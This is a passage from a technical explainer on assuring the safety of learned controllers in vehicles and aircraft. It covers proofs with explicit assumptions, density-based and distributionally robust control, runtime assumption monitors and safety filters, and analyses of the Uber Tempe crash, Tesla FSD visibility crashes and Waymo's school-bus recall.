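The proof allows the network to be arbitrarily wrong, so a change in weather or lighting would make stops more frequent but could not invalidate the proof. This is an advantage over a proof that relies on an error rate, but only where stopping is safe. An aircraft can usually stop on a taxiway, whereas a car that stops on a motorway creates another hazard.

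The network itself remains unverified. A complete proof would have to show that the camera and TaxiNet always satisfy the assumption, which Păsăreanu and colleagues consider infeasible. Verification tools can handle only networks of modest size and cover only part of the possible inputs. Engineers would also need a mathematical model of the camera and of every change in light and weather that affects its images.

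### Keeping the system near its training data

Another approach is to keep a learned controller in situations where its errors should be small. Allowing only actions with enough similar examples in the training data does not ensure this, because a familiar action can lead to an unfamiliar situation. Suppose the data contain many cars driving at 60 km/h on a straight road and many at 30 km/h in the bend beyond it, but almost no hard braking. A car that stays at 60 km/h matches the data until it nears the bend, where every remaining option, such as braking hard or taking the bend at 60 km/h, is rare in the data.

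Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, therefore judge an action by the rarest situation it will lead to, assuming the best choices afterwards. Let $P(s,a)$ be the density of the training data at state $s$ and action $a$. Their function is

$$G(s_0,a_0) = \min_{a_1,a_2,\dots}\;\max_{t\ge 0}\;\big[-\log P(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Suppose keeping to 60 km/h has a density of 0.20 now but leads to a situation where the best option has a density of 0.01. Slowing down has a density of 0.10 now and at least 0.10 afterwards. A rule that requires a density of at least 0.05 now allows both actions. The same limit applied to $G$ allows only slowing down.

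If $G(s_0,a_0) \le -\log c$, some sequence of later actions is guaranteed to keep the density at $c$ or above forever. This guarantee holds if each state and action fully determine the next state, and if $G$ is correct for the real machine and the real data distribution. The controller must also keep choosing actions within the limit.

In practice, engineers have to learn $G$ from the same data, which weakens the guarantee. Kang and colleagues' bound includes the errors in the learned functions. It also decays over time if the learning method gives less weight to the distant future. With a discount of 1% per step, a guaranteed probability of 1% falls to about 0.0003% after 100 steps, even without learning errors. Kang and colleagues also give a bound without this decay for systems that settle after a limited time.

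They tested the method on a simulated hopping robot, a lunar lander and the control of a patient's blood glucose. It earned more reward than an unrestricted controller, a controller limited by present density alone and a controller limited by disagreement between several models. The choice of $c$ mattered, however, because the robot fell over when the limit was too loose and stood still when it was too strict.

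Kang and colleagues acknowledge that staying near the training data does not guarantee accurate predictions. It does not guarantee safe behaviour either, since tailgating would count as near the data if the recorded drivers followed too closely. The method also helps only with shifts that the controller can avoid through its own actions. It could keep a steering controller from drifting to the edge of the lane, where the expert never drove, but it could not help with fog, which the controller's actions cannot remove.

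### Control that tolerates a bounded shift

*Distributionally robust control* looks for the controller that performs best under the worst distribution in a given family, as *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* (2026) explains. The family often contains every distribution within a certain *Wasserstein distance* of a reference distribution. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If a model predicts that cars stop around 3 metres short of a line, and the distribution for real cars has the same shape but is centred around 2.5 metres, the distance is 0.5 metres.

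Such a controller is protected only if the real distribution lies within the chosen distance. Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan (2025), in *L1-DRAC*, design a controller that keeps it there. Engineers start with a known model of the machine and a controller that works for that model. An additional program predicts the machine's state, compares the prediction with the measured state and attributes the difference to unknown forces. It then adjusts the command to counteract those forces, with a filter to remove rapid changes. The design goal is a distance $\rho$, known in advance, such that

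$$W(X_t, X_t^*) < \rho \quad\text{for all } t \text{ in } [0,T]$$

where $X_t$ is the distribution of the real machine's state at time $t$ and $X_t^*$ is the distribution the model predicts.

The conditions are demanding. The modelled machine must be stable without noise, and engineers must know how quickly the unknown forces can grow as the state changes. Forces that the commands cannot counteract must be weak compared with the machine's own stability. The controller must also measure the full state.

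A bound on the distance $W$ supports a safety claim only when the modelled path keeps some clearance from the obstacle. If that clearance is always at least $m$ metres and $W$ is based on squared distances, Markov's inequality limits the probability of a collision at any given moment to $(\rho/m)^2$. With $\rho = 0.1$ metres and a clearance of 1 metre, the limit is 1%. Lowering it to 0.03% requires a clearance of almost 6 metres, so the guarantee is loose for rare accidents.

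*Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (Hakobyan, Nazarians and colleagues, 2026) combines the method with a planner that also allows for uncertain obstacles. In simulation, a robot followed four routes 100 times each. It failed in 8% to 86% of runs without the adaptive program, depending on the route, and in only one of 400 runs with it.

These results are encouraging, but they do not fully test the guarantee, because Hakobyan and colleagues started from the certified distance and then tuned it to balance caution and performance. The guarantee applies only at the moments when the planner updates, and only if the planner finds a plan that meets its safety limit. It also assumes that obstacles do not react to the robot, though pedestrians often do. Hakobyan and colleagues leave learned perception to future work.

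In a car, this kind of control could compensate for a heavier load or a slope in ordinary driving. It would help less with emergency braking, because the theory sets no upper limit on the command, whereas a car in an emergency stop may already be using all the grip its tyres have. The theory also requires accurate measurements of the car's state, which a camera in fog may not provide.

### What the braking proof assumes

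A proof gives a hazard analysis an explicit list of assumptions, often with numerical limits. For the braking example, the list is:

| Assumption | What could make it false | When engineers can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate is at most 17 m when the person is 10 to 15 m away. | Fog, sleet or a dirty windscreen | On samples before release, then in service |
| The car decelerates by at least 5 m/s². | Worn tyres or ice | In service |
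| The car travels at 10 m/s or less. | A faster driver | Continuously in service |
| A new estimate arrives every half-second. | An overloaded processor | Before release |
| The person is at least 19 m ahead at the first estimate and does not move closer. | A child who runs out between parked cars | Only in each encounter |

The last two conditions were not among the six originally listed for the brake's safety claim. The calculation needed a starting distance, so the engineers had to write one down. They can now ask how often people step out closer than that.

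Proving the result does not make any of these assumptions true. The list also leaves out whatever the model omits. For example, the calculation above ignores the delay before the brakes take effect. If that delay is 0.2 seconds, the car travels another 2 metres and needs up to 12 metres to stop. The proof guarantees only 11, so the car can hit the person even though the mathematics is correct.

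## Checking in operation that the assumptions still hold

Engineers can check only some of the braking proof's five assumptions before the car goes on sale. For the others they need an *assumption monitor*, a check that runs while the system operates and estimates whether a safety assumption still holds. When a monitor raises an alarm, a *fallback* takes over, such as a simpler controller, a cautious manoeuvre or a human. For the emergency brake, the fallback might be a lower speed limit in fog or a warning to the driver that the brake is unavailable.

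### What a monitor can watch

| What the monitor watches | Example for the brake | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declared conditions | A sensor measures visibility and light. | A condition that the written domain omits, such as sleet |
| Likeness to the training data | A program flags unusual camera images. | A familiar-looking image that leads to a wrong answer |
| An assumption of a proof | The car compares its deceleration with the 5 m/s² in the proof. | Poor grip, until the car brakes hard |
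| Nearness to danger | The car compares the distance ahead with its stopping distance. | A person whom no sensor has found |
| Slow change across a fleet | The maker counts the encounters in fog each month. | Anything the cars do not report |

Declared conditions are the easiest to monitor, because monitoring them requires no knowledge of the learned component. A wind gauge could have kept the simulated delivery drone on the ground in strong wind. But the engineers still have to know what wind limit to set, and the drone's tests left that unclear.

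The assumptions of a proof are harder to check. Braking gently at 2 m/s² shows that a car's tyres have enough grip for that deceleration, but not that they have enough for the 5 m/s² the proof requires. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point out that some verified properties depend on physical states that no sensor measures, or on the future, and that others take too long to check. For example, the braking proof assumes that the person does not move closer, which no monitor can confirm until the encounter is over.

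### Familiar inputs and wrong answers

An *out-of-distribution detector* is a program that flags inputs unlike the training data. It scores each input and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The score can be the input's distance from the nearest training examples, a model's estimate of how sparse the training data are near the input, or the disagreement among several networks trained separately for the same task.

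Engineers can set the threshold by running the detector on familiar examples kept out of training and choosing a value above, say, 90% of the scores. With a small correction for sample size, this procedure (*conformal prediction*) guarantees that the detector has at least a 90% probability of accepting a new input from the same source as those examples. The guarantee limits false alarms but does not cover how many unfamiliar inputs the detector will catch.

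An unfamiliar input also does not always lead to an error. Suppose a detector flags every foggy encounter on the coast and no clear ones. The flagged encounters would include 98% of the brake's failures there, but the brake fails in only 2% of foggy encounters. The detector would be useful if the fallback is to drive more slowly, but its flags would be a poor reason for an emergency stop.

The opposite case, an input that looks familiar but produces a large error, is more dangerous. In *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) found one way it arises. They studied networks that predict, in a compressed form, what a robot's camera will show after each possible command. A planner can use these predictions to reject commands that lead somewhere unfamiliar.

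In their main example, a simulated vehicle steers around an obstacle at constant speed. The training data contained only runs without a collision. Many images came from near the obstacle, but steering there varied little because runs in which the vehicle steered the wrong way ended in a crash and were left out. The network therefore had little chance to learn what other steering commands would do, and it predicted nearly the same result for very different commands. As a result, its prediction for steering into the obstacle resembled the safe runs.

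The detectors worked from these predictions and often accepted them as familiar even as the errors grew. The average nearest-neighbour score stayed below the 90% threshold no matter how much the researchers changed the steering. Disagreement between networks sometimes fell as the commands became less familiar, because the networks made the same mistake. The density score responded best but still accepted some dangerous commands.

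A short calculation shows why this happens. Let $d$ be the difference between a command and a familiar one. Near the familiar command, suppose that the true outcome changes by at least $m\,d$, but the prediction by at most $L\,d$. If the prediction for the familiar command is off by $\varepsilon_0$, then

$$\text{prediction error} \ge (m-L)\,d - \varepsilon_0, \qquad \text{rise in score} \le K L\, d$$

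where $K$ is the most the score can change per unit of change in the prediction. Take $m = 1$, $\varepsilon_0 = 0.05$, $K = 1$ and a familiar command whose score is 0.3 below the threshold. If $L = 0.2$, the detector accepts every command up to $d = 1.5$, where the error is at least 1.15. If $L = 0.8$, it is certain to accept commands only up to $d = 0.375$, where the calculation guarantees an error of just 0.025.

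Yu and colleagues therefore changed the training rather than the detector, adding a penalty for predictions that respond too weakly to commands in regions with plenty of data. They then ran the vehicle and a real robot on randomly chosen commands, with a detector to reject unfamiliar ones, and counted the runs without a collision.

| Test | Score | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
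| Simulated vehicle, 200 trials | Nearest neighbour | 60% | 80% |
| | Density | 91% | 96% |
| | Disagreement | 38% | 44% |
| Real robot, 50 trials | Nearest neighbour | 24% | 38% |
| | Density | 90% | 100% |
| | Disagreement | 15% | 75% |

The penalty helped in all six comparisons, but the choice of score usually mattered more. Even after 50 runs without a collision, the true failure rate could still be about 6%. In another test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack without dropping the top one. Tightening the threshold from 90% to 80% left failures at about 5% but raised the share of unfinished attempts from 5% to 16%.

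Yu and colleagues claim only that errors become easier to detect for unfamiliar commands, not that the predictions become accurate. Their method does not address unfamiliar images, such as those in fog. But the gap in their data is probably common, because recordings of careful drivers contain many people near the road and very few cars steering towards them.

### One confidence from several monitors

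A proof usually depends on several assumptions, so engineers need a way to combine their monitors. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, propose a method with three steps:

1. Prove that the system is safe if certain assumptions hold.
2. Build a monitor for each assumption. From the observations so far, it estimates the probability that the assumption holds. This estimate is its *confidence*.
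3. Combine the confidences into one figure for the whole proof.

A monitor is *calibrated* if its confidences match what happens. Among all the times it gives 0.9, the assumption should hold 90% of the time. Let $M$ be the monitor's confidence in assumption $A$. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and frequency, and the *conservative calibration error* is the largest overestimate:

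$$\text{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\Pr(A \mid M) - M\big|, \qquad \text{CCE} = \max_{p}\,\big[\,p - \Pr(A \mid M = p)\big]$$

Ruchkin and colleagues introduced the second measure because they regard missed alarms as unsafe and false alarms as safe. That is reasonable if the fallback is harmless, but emergency braking on a clear road can cause a crash. They calibrate a monitor by fitting a curve that corrects its output, using recorded runs in which they know whether the assumption held. They can make the curve more cautious by penalising overconfidence more heavily.

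Suppose the monitors for the brake give confidences of 0.95 that the distance estimates are accurate enough, 0.90 that the tyres grip and 0.98 that new estimates arrive on time. If the assumptions are independent, the probability that all three hold is the product:

$$0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.98 \approx 0.84$$

A weighted average is the other simple option. Ruchkin and colleagues give more weight to monitors whose outputs vary less. With equal weights, the average is about 0.94. If the car switches to its fallback below 0.90, it would switch if it used the product but not if it used the average.

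The average is too high, because the three assumptions cannot all hold more often than the least likely one, which has a probability of 0.90. Changing the weights does not help, since no weighted average is lower than its lowest input. If the assumptions are not independent, the probability that all three hold could be anywhere from 0.83, if no two ever fail together, to 0.90, if the other two fail only when the tyre assumption does. The product is close to the low, cautious end of this range.

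Ruchkin and colleagues describe independence as a conservative assumption unless the failures share a cause. However, when all the assumptions have to hold, a shared cause makes the product of their probabilities more conservative, because the failures overlap. The researchers' warning about shared causes applies to redundant parts, such as two sensors that snow can cover at the same time.

They also prove limits on the error of the combined confidence for two monitors, under several conditions, including independence. If each monitor is off by at most 0.05 and its outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2, the expected calibration error of the product is at most 0.14. For an equally weighted average, the limit is 0.60, which is too high to be useful. No such limits exist yet for three monitors, so the brake example goes beyond what they proved.

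### When a failed assumption means danger

A proof does not cover what happens when its assumptions fail. The brake may still stop in time on worn tyres if the person is far enough away. An alarm is informative only if failed assumptions usually lead to failures of the system, and Ruchkin and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let $e_1$ be an upper limit on the chance that a run is safe although the model does not include it. Let $e_2$ be the same limit for runs that the model includes but the assumptions exclude. Then

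$$\Pr(\text{safe} \mid \text{assumptions fail}) \le e_1 + e_2$$

With limits of 5% and 10%, at most 15% of the runs with failed assumptions are safe. This bound gives engineers a reason to monitor the weakest assumption that supports their proof, since monitoring a stricter one would raise alarms over harmless errors.

Ruchkin and colleagues tried the method on two simulated systems with neural-network controllers. The *mountain car*, a standard test problem, has a weak engine and must rock back and forth to get up a hill, in this case within 110 steps. One monitor checks the starting position and the sensor errors, and the other checks whether the recent motion fits the model. In about half the runs, the hill was steeper than assumed in the proof. The second system is an underwater vehicle that must stay 10 to 50 metres from a pipeline. In about a third of its runs, a fin got stuck. When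 the assumptions failed, the car still succeeded 18% of the time and the vehicle 6%.

The table shows how well the confidences predicted safety. The ranking score is the probability that a random safe case received a higher confidence than a random unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Confidence used | Car: ranking score | Car: largest overestimate | Underwater vehicle: ranking score | Underwater vehicle: largest overestimate |
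|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting or current state only | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Fit to the model only | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.42 |

The product avoided overestimates better than either monitor alone and much better than the average. But its overestimate was still 0.18, so a confidence of 0.95 could mean that the system is safe only 77% of the time. That is far too imprecise for a brake that should fail in 0.03% of encounters.

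Penalising overconfidence more heavily removed the product's overestimate for the underwater vehicle but hardly changed it for the car. One of the car's monitors became more cautious on average but less so when its confidence was 0.9 or higher, which is when a system would continue without its fallback. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such confidences as an early warning rather than as the final judgement on safety.

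A combined confidence figure also doesn't show which assumption is in doubt. The car can use it to decide whether to act, but it needs the separate figures to choose a response, because it should slow down in fog, brake earlier on worn tyres, and tell the driver that the brake is unavailable if its processor is overloaded. Zheng and colleagues, who include Ruchkin, also warn against merging proofs, test statistics, simulation results and operating records into one confidence score, because these kinds of evidence differ in strength and rest on different assumptions.

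### How often an alarm is real

Suppose a monitor detects 95% of bad conditions, raises a false alarm in 1% of checks under good conditions, and conditions are bad in 0.1% of checks. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.09$$

In 100,000 checks, the monitor finds 95 of the 100 bad cases and raises 999 false alarms. A driver who gets about ten false alarms for every real one may start to ignore them all.

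The probability that an alarm is real therefore depends on where the car is. In a region where conditions are bad in 20% of checks, 96% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. Where bad conditions are rare, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real.

One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for three alarms in a row. If the errors were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall from 1% to 0.0001%, and the detection rate from 95% to 86%. But successive camera images are very similar, so a mistake in one is likely to recur in the next, and the false-alarm rate would fall by less. Waiting for two more images also delays the response by 0.2 seconds at ten images a second.

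### How early an alarm has to come

Let $v$ be the car's speed, $t$ the delay between the alarm and the start of braking, and $a$ the deceleration. To stop in time, the car needs the alarm at a distance of at least

$$v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 20 \times 0.5 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 6} \approx 43 \text{ metres}$$

for a speed of 20 m/s (72 km/h), a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s². Several changes would increase this distance:

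| Change | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| The monitor waits for two more images | 47 m |
| The driver is the fallback and needs 2 seconds to react | 73 m |
| Worn tyres halve the deceleration | 77 m |

Some monitors need more time than this to collect evidence. The underwater vehicle's second monitor compares the last four observations with the model, and the vehicle's controller acts once every two seconds. If observations arrive at the same rate, four of them span six seconds. A car at 20 m/s travels 120 metres in that time.

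In fog, it is risky to rely on a monitor that looks for signs of trouble only once a person is in the car's path. When visibility is 50 metres, a person 43 metres away keeps only about 7% of their contrast, so there may be little in the image for any monitor to react to. A monitor that measures visibility can slow the car before anyone is in its path. At 10 m/s, the car needs only 13 metres to stop.

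### Filters on a learned controller's commands

In *run-time assurance*, a separate program monitors the system's state and the learned controller's commands, and intervenes when a command would be unsafe. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three designs. A filter changes each command as little as necessary. A switch carries out a planned safety manoeuvre and then returns control. A latched design keeps the fallback in control until the system meets a stated condition.

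Zheng and colleagues recommend such arrangements for systems that contain large pretrained models. The learned controller proposes actions, and a much simpler, verified controller can take over. As doubt grows, the system could first narrow the conditions in which it operates, then block individual actions, and finally hand over control. Their paper is a research agenda and does not test this design. They also note that engineers may have to choose the alarm thresholds from tests, which provide evidence but not a guarantee.

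A filter has to act before the system reaches a state from which no command can save it. For a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at distance $x$, the distance left over after a full stop is

$$h = x - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The filter keeps $h$ from becoming negative. One common rule allows $h$ to shrink by no more than a fixed fraction of itself per second, so the limit tightens as the margin disappears. Among the commands that satisfy the rule, the filter chooses the one closest to the learned controller's request. With a speed of 20 m/s, a maximum deceleration of 6 m/s² and a fraction of 1 per second, the rule gives these limits:

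| Distance to the obstacle | Margin $h$ | Limit on the command |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 26.7 m | Accelerate at no more than 2 m/s² |
| 45 m | 11.7 m | Brake at 2.5 m/s² or more |
| 40 m | 6.7 m | Brake at 4 m/s² or more |
| 33.3 m | 0 | Brake at 6 m/s² |

If the learned controller commands a constant speed at 45 metres, the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s². If the controller commands braking at 3 m/s², the filter does not change the command. The calculation ignores delays. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, the engineers would have to subtract another 10 metres from the margin.

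The filter requires the distance to the obstacle as an input. If it gets that distance from the same camera as the pedestrian detector and the detector misses someone, the margin appears large and the filter passes every command. Such a filter can correct bad decisions only about people the car has detected.

### The filter as a source of hazards

Hobbs and colleagues applied STPA to a neural network under a filter of this kind, and they believe they were the first to do so. They analyzed a planned flight test called Have Leash, in which a network trained by reinforcement learning would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. The filter would prevent collisions and keep the wingman inside the test area. A separate envelope monitor would track quantities such as airspeed, roll and airframe load, and would hand control to an onboard safety pilot if any exceeded its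 limits. The pilot could also take over at any time.

In the analysis, the filter is one more controller whose commands can be unsafe. This leads to requirements on the filter itself:

| What could go wrong | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The filter passes a command that leads to a collision or out of the test area. | It must correct such commands. |
| Its correction overstresses the aircraft or injures the pilot. | Its manoeuvres must respect the limits of the structure, the flight envelope and the human body. |
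| It intervenes without need. | It must act only when necessary. |
| It fails or cannot find a safe command. | It must inform the pilot and send an error signal that switches control to the pilot. |

Other problems arise between safeguards that each work as designed. A sharp turn to avoid a collision could exceed the envelope monitor's limits and trigger a handover to the pilot mid-manoeuvre. The engineers therefore have to design the filter to stay within those limits, but Hobbs and colleagues leave open how much margin it needs. The crew may also have to change the boundary of the test area during the flight. If the new boundary is too close, even a perfect filter cannot keep the aircraft inside it. The analysis led the team to require that any new boundary be checked before it reaches the filter, and that the pilot be warned immediately if the change is not feasible.

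The pilot also has to know that the filter does not enforce the team's softer rules, such as staying out of the lead aircraft's jet wash. A pilot who expected it to enforce them might intervene too late.

Hobbs and colleagues describe the filter as completely independent of the network, but in their control diagram the network, the filter and the envelope monitor all receive the same position reports. A plausible but wrong position for the lead aircraft could mislead both the network and the filter. The team requires both aircraft to check the reports for unreasonable values. The safety pilot can also see the lead aircraft through the window, but this safeguard would be lost if the wingman flew without a pilot.

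The team also expects the pilots or the ground crew to notice any condition outside the plan and end the test. This seems reasonable for a scripted flight in daylight and good weather with no other traffic nearby, but a driver on a foggy coast has no comparable support. The team says engineers should set acceptable rates of missed detections and false alarms during design, but it proposes no figures, and the study contains no flight results.

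### Assumptions that fail slowly

Some assumptions fail too slowly for any single car to detect. A *leading indicator* is a sign of growing risk that appears before an accident. Leveson and Thomas derive such indicators from the assumptions behind a system's safety, which STPA helps identify. One of their examples is TCAS, which warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them whether to climb or descend. Its designers assumed that air traffic would reach at most 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile by 1990 and not exceed that for the next 20 years. They also assumed that all aircraft carry working transponders, which TCAS needs to detect them.

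In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after several assumptions about TCAS had failed. Two air traffic controllers were supposed to be on duty, but for some time there had been fewer at night. Pilots were supposed to follow TCAS if it conflicted with a controller's instructions, and airlines were supposed to train them to do so, but the airline involved had not done this for a long time. Comparing the staffing and training with these assumptions could have revealed both problems before the collision.

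An assumption can also go uncorrected after an accident. Leveson describes a chemical company that in the 1970s judged a catalyst to be inert. The catalyst's composition and manufacture changed over the years, and two of the company's plants had explosions related to it. The designers of a new plant still treated it as inert, and that plant later had a serious accident too.

Leveson and Thomas recommend recording four things for each indicator: the assumption, how to check it, when to check it and what to do if it is false. For the brake, the record might begin like this:

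| Assumption | How to check it | When | Action if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog accompanies no more than 1% of encounters. | Count encounters in poor visibility across the fleet. | Every month and before sales begin in a new region | Limit the speed in fog, and collect and test more foggy scenes. |
| Tyres allow braking at 5 m/s². | Measure tread depth and review hard stops. | At every service | Replace the tyres, or start braking earlier. |
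| Drivers keep watching the road. | Review how often drivers had not reacted when the brake acted. | Every three months | Change the warnings or add a camera that watches the driver. |

The new sales region is an example of a *signpost*, an event that triggers a check. Signposts reduce the work of checking, since many assumptions can fail only after a particular change. Engineers can also prevent some of these failures through design, for example by making it impossible to switch off the brake by accident, and they can prepare a fallback for others.

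The maker can detect small changes by counting across a fleet. Suppose the cars report 1,000 encounters a month, of which about ten should be in fog, and the maker investigates whenever the number in fog reaches 20. If nothing has changed, this happens in about 0.3% of months, or once in 25 years. If the share of fog has doubled to 2%, it happens in about half of all months, so the maker would probably notice within a few months. On the coast, where about 200 of the 1,000 encounters would be in fog, the first month would be enough. A single car with ten encounters a year would need decades to collect the same evidence.

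Leveson and Thomas distrust probabilities in this work because, they argue, nobody can accurately predict the probability of future events, and giving a number makes reviewers less likely to question the reasoning behind it. This is a fair objection to a guess about how attentive drivers will be in five years, but it applies less to a count of foggy encounters, because those have already happened.

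Noticing a failed assumption helps only if someone acts on it. Leveson and Thomas warn that people tend to explain away signs that conflict with their other goals, such as meeting a sales target. They advise organisations to agree on the response in advance and, where necessary, to make people outside the project responsible for the checks. If the indicators fail to prevent an accident, investigators should find out whether nobody had identified the assumption, nobody had checked it, or somebody had seen the warning and done nothing.

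## Finding the cause after a failure in service

After an accident, investigators work backwards from the harm to the assumption that failed. One method is CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), Leveson's counterpart to STPA. Analysts draw the control structure as it was on the day of the accident, including managers and regulators. For each controller, they ask what it did, what information it had, and why its action made sense at the time, rather than looking for a single root cause.

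Official US records are detailed enough to trace four recent failures of automated driving from a condition on the road to the harm or risk of harm.

### A pedestrian who kept changing class

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent US agency, reconstructed the last seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

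| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
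| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Plan to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Alert to the operator, plan to slow gradually |

The software predicted where an object was going partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. After each change, it treated the woman as stationary, or as a vehicle or bicycle that would stay in the next lane, while she walked steadily towards the car's path.

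By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would have had to brake harder than Uber's limit of 7 m/s² to avoid the pedestrian. In such an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms. No alert sounded when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake at the limit only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would slow the car gradually.

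The car hit her at about 63 km/h. Police calculated that it could have braked at about 9 m/s² on that road. Braking that hard from 1.2 seconds before impact, with 0.2 seconds for the brakes to take effect, would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 km/h, by a rough calculation.

Two assumptions failed. The design made no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it relied on the operator to watch the road. A CAST analysis would look at four controllers:

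| Controller | What it did | Its picture of the situation | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Did not brake for a person crossing | An object standing still or staying in the next lane | The object's earlier positions |
| Operator | Looked down for about five of the last six seconds | Probably that the car would cope, as on earlier drives | An alert before the last 0.2 seconds |
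| Uber's test group | Relied on one operator as the main safeguard | That operators would watch the road | Effective oversight of operators |
| Arizona's transportation department | Let testing continue with too little oversight | Unclear | Adequate oversight of automated-vehicle tests |

The NTSB names the operator's inattention as the probable cause and the company's weak safety culture as a contributing factor. The CAST table makes it harder to end the analysis with the operator. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and a camera inside the car recorded her throughout. On the first loop that evening, it filmed her looking down for 26.5 seconds on the same street. The company had therefore identified the assumption that operators watch the road and had equipment to test it, but its oversight was ineffective.

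The car also had a Volvo emergency brake, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the car's brake module had no way to rank their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. With Volvo's brake active, the simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

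Learned components usually do the job of classifying objects from sensor data, and here the classification was unstable. But engineers had chosen the rules that discarded the positions, delayed the braking and limited its force, and they could have designed those rules to tolerate an unstable classifier.

NTSB does not list distribution shift among the causes. The road was dry and lit, Uber permitted testing at night, and its cars had covered the route about 50,000 times. People pushing bicycles across the road may have been rare in the training data, but that is a guess. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history and to brake at its limit even when braking can only make a collision less severe. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told NTSB that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is weak evidence of a general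 improvement, because Uber already knew which encounter the software had to handle.

### Late warnings in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it. It observes the road only with cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added a program to detect when the cameras could no longer see well enough. This *degradation detection system* is an assumption monitor, with the driver as the fallback.

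NHTSA began an inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian, as Electrek (2026) reports. By March 2026 the inquiry covered nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes a common pattern in which glare or something in the air, such as dust, obscures the cameras' view, and the monitor does not detect the problem or alerts the driver only just before the crash. In other crashes that the agency found in Tesla's responses, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

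Tesla built the monitor because it had foreseen poor visibility, but it is doubtful that the monitor recognises poor visibility early enough for a driver to act. Tesla began work on an update on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to the agency. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly. The agency thinks this could have led to under-reporting, so the count of nine may be too low. The hypothetical brake has the same weakness, because it leaves no record when it fails to detect a pedestrian.

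NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026 and added six possibly related incidents (NHTSA, 2026). In July it sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (NHTSA, 2026), asking how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in the data used to train, validate and test two versions of the monitor. It also asked for each version's counts of correct and false alarms, its thresholds, and any conditions it cannot recognise. These questions imply that the monitor is itself a learned classifier with a threshold that engineers set.

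Other questions concern the driver. The agency asks why Tesla changed the colour of one warning from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. It also asks whether public statements by the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, are accurate. One is Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", which gives a driver who believes it little reason to take over in fog.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. The analysis still appeared to be open in October, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reported that it covered about 3.2 million vehicles. Until the counts of images affected by fog or glare are public, nobody outside the company can tell whether the monitor was trained on too few of them. Some images may also have contained too little information for any detector to work.

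The same article describes a Tesla that hit a parked police car in California on 13 October 2026. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility contributed to the crash, so it does not yet belong with the other nine.

### Cars that left stopped school buses too early

In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars stopped or slowed for school buses, then drove on while the buses still had their red lights flashing or their stop arms out. In STPA's terms, the cars ended a safe action too soon. Waymo explained the cause in a mandatory filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

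The cars already had features to stop them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting at a school bus sometimes calculated that it was obstructing the bus and moved off. The implicit assumption was that the rule against obstruction would never override the requirement to wait.

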